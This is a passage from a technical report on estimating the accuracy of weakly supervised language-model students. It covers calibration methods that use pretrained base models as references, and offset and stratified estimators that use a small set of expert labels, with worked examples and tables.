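Kong and colleagues prove that if the reference is calibrated, projection reduces the strong model's expected loss by at least the distance it moves the probabilities. This holds for squared error and any other proper loss that meets some technical conditions. A loss is proper if it is lowest on average when a model gives the true probabilities. The true probabilities must lie somewhere in the reference-compatible set. Because that set has no dents or holes, moving to its nearest point brings the strong model's probabilities closer to every point in it, including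 the true ones. Conversely, they prove that if the two models are mutually calibrated, no change to the strong model's probabilities is guaranteed to help.

However, a lower loss does not always mean a better estimate of accuracy. In the example, the strong model predicts "no" for group A with confidence 0.9 and "yes" for group B with confidence 0.7, so AC is 0.8. Projection changes both confidences to 0.8, which leaves AC the same. This estimate is correct if the true rates of "yes" are 20% and 80%. But rates of 80% and 20% fit the reference equally well, and with those rates the model is right only 20% of the time. The guarantee holds even then, because the average squared distance from the true rates falls from 0.37 to 0.36.

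The guarantee also depends on how well calibrated the reference is. Kong and colleagues show that the improvement is at least

A − B × √(reference's calibration error)

Here A is the guaranteed improvement with a perfect reference, and B measures how much the projection changes the slope of the loss. By our calculation for the squared-error example, this formula guarantees an improvement only if the true overall rate is within 0.25 percentage points of the reference's 50%. In that example, the projection actually helps whenever the true rate is above 45%. A projection may therefore help even when the formula can't guarantee it.

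### Why the supervisor is a poor reference for its own student

The supervisor looks like a natural reference, since Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. But a student that has fitted its supervisor's soft labels never contradicts them. The proof is an original derivation from Kong and colleagues' definition:

1. Let w be the supervisor's probability of yes on a question, and q the student's. If the student is calibrated to the soft labels, then among questions where it gives yes a probability of q, the average of w is q.
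2. Imagine that a lottery decided the true answers, with each question's answer being yes with probability w.
3. The supervisor would be calibrated, because the answer would be yes on a share w of the questions where it gives probability w.
4. The student would also be calibrated. Among questions where it gives probability q, the share with the answer yes would be the average of w, which is q.

The two models are therefore mutually calibrated, whatever the real answers are. Projection does not change the student's probabilities, even if they are far from the truth. The student from earlier that answers every question correctly with a confidence of 0.58 would keep that confidence, and AC would still be 42 points too low. The supervisor in that example is perfectly calibrated, so the method's main assumption holds, but the method still does not help.

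Hard labels can produce a contradiction. Suppose that the supervisor always has confidence 0.7, that the copying student always has confidence 0.905, and that each model answers yes half the time. If both were calibrated, the student's accuracy would be 0.905, but their agreement limits it to 0.795. Projection would lower the student's confidence to 0.795, reducing the error in its AC from 18 points to 7. A correcting student that always has confidence 0.755 produces no contradiction, because 0.755 is within its range of 0.455 to 0.945, so projection would leave its AC 12 points too low.

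Sharpening can also raise a student's confidence above the limit on its accuracy. If the copying student were trained on soft labels with the auxiliary confidence loss at α = 0.75, its AC would rise from 0.662 to 0.916, according to the earlier formula. The limit is 0.795, so the evaluator would know that the confidence was too high. The same loss would raise the perfect student's confidence to 0.895, which the evaluator could not rule out because that student's accuracy could be anything from 0.4 to 1.

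Mutual calibration therefore detects sharpening only when no set of true answers could justify the confidence. Comparing each student's confidence directly with the soft labels would detect the sharpening in both students, but would not show that the sharpening had brought the perfect student's confidence closer to its accuracy.

### The pretrained model as a reference

To correct a student trained on soft labels, the reference needs information that didn't come from those labels. One option is the student's base model, which was trained only to predict text and has not been fine-tuned. Several studies have found that base models are better calibrated than the chat models built from them. Three methods use this difference, though the researchers tested them on ordinary chat models rather than weakly supervised students.

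The simplest idea is to choose a temperature that makes the tuned model's probabilities match the base model's on unlabelled questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, explain why this makes the tuned model underconfident. The base model's confidence reflects the base model's accuracy, and fine-tuning usually makes a model more accurate. If a calibrated base model is right 65% of the time and the tuned model 71%, matching their average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 65% for the tuned model, which is 6 points too low.

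Disagreements between the two models make the problem worse. If the base model favours "no" on a yes-or-no question and the tuned model favours "yes", changing the temperature can't change which answer the tuned model favours. The closest it can get to the base model is a probability of 0.5, which requires an infinite temperature, so every disagreement pushes the temperature up. Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, but it can fail with three or more. For example, if both models nearly rule out the third option, a finite temperature can fit better than an infinite one.

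Their solution, called DACA, fits the temperature only on questions where the two models give the same answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it reduced the calibration error of Google's Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 points to 8.6. Temperature scaling with true labels reduced the error to 9.7 points, although it used only a small labelled set for each subject.

The reference can be a model other than the tuned model's own base model. On medical exam questions, DACA reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2 points to between 7.0 and 8.0 with each of three much smaller base models from other developers. DACA also worked on models tuned in different ways. The closest case to a weakly supervised student was a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned only with supervised fine-tuning, and its error fell from 14.9 points to 4.6.

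Kong and colleagues tested projection on three families of 8-billion-parameter models, using each base model as the reference for its chat version. They learned the replacements from 1,531 unlabelled questions for MMLU and for MMLU-Redux, a version with faulty questions removed. For CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, they used 9,741 unlabelled questions. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points on two of the benchmarks.

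| Model and benchmark | Base model | Chat model | After projection | After DACA | Temperature scaling with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1, MMLU-Redux | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Ministral-3, MMLU-Redux | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 6.1 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 3.6 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
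| Ministral-3, CommonsenseQA | 13.5 | 16.9 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 11.1 |

Projection reduced the error by more than 40% in every case, including on the full MMLU, and accuracy hardly changed. Projection can help even when the reference is poorly calibrated, as the last row shows.

The reference must also be informative. Kong and colleagues tested a calibrated but uninformative reference by shuffling the answer options and giving every option the same probability. With this reference, Qwen3's error on MMLU-Redux fell only from 12.7 points to 11.5. They attribute the weaker results for Llama to its base model, which often had low confidence and so did little to constrain the chat model.

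The method first rounds confidence to a grid, in steps of 0.01 by default. The step size is hard to choose without true labels. Reducing it to 0.002 lowered Llama's error on MMLU-Redux from 13.4 points to 5.1, but raised Qwen3's from 3.5 to 9.9.

### Asking the base model to score the answer

The third method can also handle written answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the tuned model's answer to the base model and uses the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. To avoid running a second model each time, it also trains a linear map that converts the tuned model's final internal state into an approximation of the base model's. The base model's output layer then turns this approximation into probabilities.

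On trivia questions, re-scoring cut the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 17.3 points to 3.1, and the linear map cut it to 3.9. The results were much weaker on some other datasets. On SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, the error fell from 52.6 points to 29.6, which is still too large for estimating accuracy.

When the researchers trained the linear map on one dataset and used it on another, its calibration error was on average about the same as when both came from the same dataset. Temperature scaling with true labels did 8.9 points worse in the same test, because a temperature fitted on a dataset the model answers accurately is wrong for one it answers inaccurately. This matters to evaluators who have true labels only for easier questions.

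When re-scoring is used on multiple-choice questions, AC can't exceed the base model's mean confidence, which equals the base model's accuracy if that model is calibrated. Soft labels have a similar limit.

Kong and colleagues tried this kind of re-scoring as a baseline for multiple-choice questions. It usually reduced the calibration error, but for Ministral-3 on CommonsenseQA the error rose from 16.9 points to 24.6. Averaging the two models' confidences brought it down to 2.3. Averaging works well when one model's confidence is too high by about as much as the other's is too low, but an evaluator can't check this without true labels.

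### What the base model would reveal about a student

A base model was not trained on the weak labels, so it may give a low probability to an error that the student copied from its supervisor. But it may also give a low probability to a correct answer that the student has learned to give. An invented example shows how the three methods would handle each case.

Suppose a base model answers 100 yes-or-no questions with confidence 0.8 and gets 80 right. Two students each have confidence 0.99 in every answer:

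- The first student copies a pattern of errors from its supervisor, which leads it to reverse the base model's answer on 30 questions. The base model was right on 24 of these, so the student is right on only 6. It is also right on 56 of the other 70, for an accuracy of 62%.
- The second student has learned to correct the base model. It reverses 20 answers, and 16 of the changes are right. It is also right on 76 of the other 80, for an accuracy of 92%.

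The table gives AC after each correction, assuming that all three models answer yes half the time.

| | True accuracy | No correction | Projection | DACA | Re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student that copies errors | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Student that corrects errors | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Re-scoring estimates the first student's accuracy exactly because the base model is as well calibrated on the reversed answers as on the rest. Its estimate is 24 points too low for the second student, whose changes are mostly right. DACA gives both students the same estimate because it ignores disagreements when it fits the temperature. Projection changes confidence only as far as the contradiction requires, so it leaves the first student far too confident and doesn't change the second student's confidence.

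Re-scoring gives a low accuracy estimate to any student that often disagrees with the base model. This is useful if the evaluator suspects copying, but it would also penalise a student for learning something new. An evaluator who doesn't know which has happened can't choose the right correction from these numbers alone.

### When the base model is a bad reference

All three methods rely on the base model's confidence being informative about the target questions. The evidence for this comes mostly from factual and multiple-choice questions with known answers. A base model learns from human writing, so it may be confidently wrong where people share a misconception. The claim that base models are well calibrated is untested on questions that people can't answer reliably.

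Long reasoning may be another problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* found that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated for models that reason before answering. Its method converts token probabilities into the chance that a model would agree with itself. This reduced calibration error from 19.7 points to 6.9 on average over 36 combinations of model and dataset, while a similar method that used true labels reached 5.1. The paper warns that the method will fail if a model is consistently wrong, which may be true of a student that has learned its supervisor's systematic errors.

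An evaluator with a few true labels can at least check whether the base model is better calibrated than the tuned one. Kong and colleagues needed, on average, fewer than 200 labelled questions to confirm that it was in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and 750 in the ninth. For a weakly supervised student, the labels should come from the target questions, because a base model that is well calibrated on easy questions can be overconfident on hard ones.

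## Correcting the estimate with a small set of true labels

If experts can label a few hundred randomly chosen target questions, the evaluator can measure the gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy on them, and subtract that gap from AC. This works whatever the student is calibrated to. But most of the information comes from the labels, and using confidence usually makes the estimate only slightly more precise than the labels alone would.

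### The procedure

1. Draw questions at random from the target set and have experts answer them.
2. Score each of the student's answers 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the student's confidence.
3. Average these differences to get the offset.
4. Add the offset to AC on the unlabelled target questions.

Suppose the copying student from earlier answers 10,000 target questions, and experts label 400 of them. The student gets 292 of the 400 right (0.730), with a mean confidence of 0.911, so the offset is −0.181. Its AC on the other 9,600 questions is 0.905, and adding the offset gives an estimated accuracy of 0.724. If the 400 differences between correctness (1 or 0) and confidence have a standard deviation of 0.44, the standard error is 0.44 / √400 = 0.022. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.681 to 0.767.

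*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses this estimate for the accuracy of classifiers. It is a case of prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that combines a few true measurements with many model predictions. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the formula to survey statistics of the 1970s.

It is also the DoC formula, with a random sample of the target questions as the reference set. DoC assumes that the model is equally overconfident on the reference and target sets, which is true here except for sampling error.

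The bias disappears because the offset, averaged over many random samples, equals accuracy minus AC, so adding it to AC gives the accuracy. This argument doesn't require calibration, so it holds for a student that matches the weak labels, one that a confidence loss has sharpened, and even one whose confidence is a random number. It does require that the labels are correct and that the student wasn't trained on them.

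### How much confidence adds

The evaluator could ignore confidence and report the share of the sample that the student got right. The variance of that share is A(1 − A)/n, where A is accuracy and n the number of labels. With the offset, the variance is

[A(1 − A) + variance of confidence − 2 × covariance of confidence and correctness] / n

plus a term for the unlabelled questions that is negligible when there are many of them. If the student is calibrated to the truth, a share p of its answers at confidence p is correct, so the covariance equals the variance of confidence. The expression in brackets then becomes A(1 − A) − variance of confidence. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, prove a similar result for predictions that use everything the inputs reveal about correctness.

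At an accuracy of 0.8 and a confidence variance of 0.03, the bracketed term falls from 0.16 to 0.13. With 400 labels, this reduces the standard error from 2.0 to 1.8 percentage points, which would otherwise take 92 more labels. The next table gives the number of labels needed for a 95% interval of a given width.

| Width of interval | Scoring the sample directly | Adding a calibrated student's confidence |
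|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 246 | 200 |
| ± 3 points | 683 | 555 |
| ± 2 points | 1,537 | 1,249 |

These numbers barely depend on the size of the target set, as long as it is much larger than the sample. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) shows that, for any distribution of questions, a number of fresh labels proportional to ln(1/δ)/α² is enough to estimate accuracy to within α, with failure probability δ. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels.

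On yes-or-no questions, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, which limits how many labels it can save. If its mean is 0.8, its variance can't exceed 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so a calibrated student's confidence saves at most three labels in eight. For five image classifiers on ImageNet, Boyeau and colleagues found that the corrected estimate needed about a third fewer labels than direct scoring to reach the same precision. Those classifiers had trained on true labels and chose among 1,000 classes, so their confidence could vary more.

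When a student's confidences are all near 1, the variance and the covariance are both close to zero, so there is almost no gain. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is almost the same as the sample's accuracy.

Using confidence can also make the estimate less precise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that this happens when the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the outcome. If a student is as confident in its copied errors as in its right answers, that covariance might be zero. With the same confidence variance of 0.03, the standard error of the estimate would then rise from 2.0 points to 2.2.

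### Tuning the weight on confidence

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this by giving confidence an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = sample accuracy + λ × (mean unlabelled confidence − mean sample confidence)

A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 gives the sample's accuracy. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. With n labelled and N unlabelled questions, the most precise choice is

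λ = covariance of confidence and correctness / [(1 + n/N) × variance of confidence]

This is close to 1 for a calibrated student and 0 for one whose confidence is unrelated to correctness.

The weight can also undo the effect of the auxiliary confidence loss, according to this report's own derivation from this formula. Under the earlier formula for that loss, α = 0.75 shrinks every difference in confidence to a quarter of its size. This divides the covariance by 4 and the variance by 16, so the best weight is four times as large. If the student was calibrated to the truth before the sharpening, the best weight becomes about 4 and the standard error returns to 1.8 points. Some implementations limit the weight λ to between 0 and 1, which would leave the standard error at 1.9 points.

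The evaluator has to estimate the covariance from the same scarce labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with too few labels, tuning can give a worse estimate than ignoring confidence. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between predictions and true values exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.14 with 50 labels and 0.05 with 400. The calibrated student in the example has a correlation of 0.43, well above both, but the rule is only a guide here because correctness is not normally distributed.

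Tuning the weight on the whole sample also makes the usual confidence interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. They address this with cross-fitting, in which the evaluator uses each half of the labels to set the weight for the other half, then averages the two estimates.

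### Fitting a temperature or a threshold instead

An evaluator might use the 400 labels to fit a temperature and then report average confidence (AC). If the temperature makes average confidence equal accuracy on the labeled sample, the estimate is the same as applying the offset method to the rescaled confidences.

Ordinary temperature scaling can leave the estimate biased however many labels are used. Suppose a student has confidence 0.95 on half the questions and 0.65 on the other half but, because of copied errors, is right on 70% of the first half and 75% of the second. Its average confidence (AC) is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.725. The best temperature is about 2.8, which lowers the two confidences to 0.74 and 0.56. AC falls to 0.65, so the estimate goes from 7.5 points too high to nearly 8 points too low. The offset method would give 0.725 on average.

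Refitting ATC's threshold on the sample adds nothing useful. As with a random split of weakly labelled questions, ATC only returns the score on the labelled part, here the sample's accuracy, apart from chance differences in confidence between the two sets. For a calibrated student on yes-or-no questions, these differences make it less precise than the sample's accuracy. The following argument is original:

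1. With a large target set, ATC's variance is approximately the share of answers on the wrong side of the threshold, divided by n.
2. A calibrated student is right at least half the time at every level of confidence, so at least half of the answers below the threshold are right. Those answers make up a share 1 − A of the total.
3. The threshold balances right answers below it with wrong answers above it. Together they make up at least 1 − A of all answers, which is more than A(1 − A).

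At an accuracy of 0.8 with 400 labels, ATC's standard error would be at least 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for measuring accuracy directly on the labeled sample.

Experts could also check some of another language model's verdicts, then let it judge the remaining answers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested 56 pairings of model and judge on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Even under idealised conditions, only six pairings needed fewer human labels than scoring the answers directly.

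### Sampling agreements and disagreements separately

The evaluator can often do better by dividing the target questions into groups before sampling. Under weak supervision, an obvious division is between questions where student and supervisor agree and questions where they disagree. The estimate weights the accuracy in each group by the group's share of the target set:

accuracy = G × accuracy where they agree + (1 − G) × accuracy where they disagree

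In this invented example, the student is right on 88% of yes-or-no questions and its supervisor on 84%.

| | Share of questions | Student right | Labels in proportion to size | Labels for greatest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 80% | 95% | 320 | 256 |
| Disagree | 20% | 60% | 80 | 144 |

With 400 labels, the standard error is 1.62 points for a simple random sample, 1.47 for proportional labels and 1.36 for Neyman allocation, shown in the last column. Neyman allocation makes the number of labels in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of correctness within it. The group weights are essential because counting right answers over all 400 labels in the last column would give 82%.

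Stratifying helps only if accuracy differs between the groups. The copying student is right on 73% of the answers that match its supervisor's and on 63% of the others, a difference so small that dividing its questions this way would reduce the variance by less than 1%.

Disagreements are much more useful for finding out whether the student beats its supervisor. On yes-or-no questions the two are equally accurate wherever they agree. If q is the student's accuracy where they disagree, then

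student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = (1 − G) × (2q − 1)

Only q requires true labels. Suppose experts label 100 of the copying student's disagreements with its supervisor and find the student right on 63. Since G is 0.905, the student is ahead of its supervisor by 0.095 × (0.63 − 0.37), or 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 4.3. A random sample of 400 questions would typically contain only 38 disagreements and give an interval of about ±3 points, too wide to rule out a tie. This identity, again an original derivation, makes it possible to show that a student is better than its supervisor, which label-free methods can't do.

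### Grouping by confidence

Choi and colleagues group answers by confidence instead. Confidence only has to separate more accurate answers from less accurate ones, so it doesn't need to be calibrated. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 questions, 200 labels gave a typical error of 2.46 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size. A simple random sample would give about 2.8 points. Giving every group the same number of labels produced an error of 4.56 points, because most answers fell into a few groups and too many labels went to the small ones.

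After this kind of sampling, the offset improves the estimate only slightly. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using human labels on three sets of preference judgements and on 19 question-answering systems. When items were sampled proportionally from ten groups with similar scores, even the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

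Sharpened confidence is a poor guide to which groups need more labels. Liu and colleagues also tried giving more labels to groups whose scores implied more uncertainty. For one system, this cut the highest-scoring group's quota from 25 labels to 5, although only 77% of that group's answers were good. The squared error for the whole system rose by 72%. Sharpening the scores with a temperature of 0.5 made this kind of allocation worse in 26 of 27 cases. A weakly supervised student may repeat many copied errors with high confidence, so proportional allocation is safer.

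### What can still go wrong

**An offset measured on one version of the student can be wrong for another.** In the earlier example with double negatives, the student's AC on hard questions was 0.86 early in training and its accuracy was 0.70, an offset of −0.16. Late in training, its AC was 0.92, so the old offset gives an estimated accuracy of 0.76, but the true accuracy had fallen to 0.64. More labels for the early version would not correct this error. Mozer describes a similar error in randomised trials, where using one offset for both groups biases the measured effect by the difference between their true offsets, however many labels there are.

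The labels can be reused, because the right answer to a question doesn't depend on the student. The evaluator only has to run the new version on the same questions and recompute the offset. However, if a developer tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high. With 20 equally accurate versions, independent estimation errors and a standard error of 1.8 points, the highest estimate would be about 3.4 points too high. Real versions make similar mistakes, so the bias should be smaller, but evaluating the final version on a fresh labeled sample avoids it.

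If only easy questions are labelled, the offset has the same weakness as thresholds fitted on other questions. This can happen by accident if experts skip the questions they can't answer. Suppose they skip 10% of a random sample and the student is right on 80% of the rest. The student's accuracy on the whole sample could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, before allowing for sampling error.

**Errors in the true labels.** If experts are wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated to the student's, a student with a true accuracy of 0.80 has a measured accuracy of 0.77. If the student makes every mistake the experts make, its measured accuracy is 0.85. A larger sample doesn't reduce either error. Using a model to find the bad labels may miss most of them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 40,000 document images in a benchmark's test set, found that 11.8% of the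 labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning, which uses a model's probabilities to look for label errors, estimated between 2% and 6%.

**Calibration error measured on too few questions.** With 400 labels in ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated student would typically show an expected calibration error of 4 to 5 points by chance, because the bins' errors are added as absolute values. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, contain the true calibration error less often than they should. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator exists even in a very simple setting, and proposes an estimator that is, on average, at or below the true error. That estimator can reveal miscalibration, but it can't establish that AC is close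 to accuracy, which requires an upper limit on the error. The offset avoids this inflation because it keeps the signs, so positive and negative errors cancel.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret the estimate:

- **The labels used.** State how many there were, how the evaluator drew them, who supplied them and how many questions the experts could not answer. Say whether anyone used the same labels to train the student or choose between versions.
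- **The student's training loss.** Include whether the weak labels were hard or soft, and the weight α on any confidence loss. These determine what the student's raw confidence means.
- **The agreement rate.** Give G on the target questions, along with the supervisor's accuracy on the labelled sample if the evaluator measured it.
- **The estimate and its interval.** Name the version of the student and the method, including any groups or tuned weight, and give the uncorrected AC for comparison. For the copying student, this would be an accuracy of 72.4%, with a 95% interval of 68.1% to 76.7%, from 400 random labels and a fixed weight of 1. Its uncorrected AC was 90.5%.
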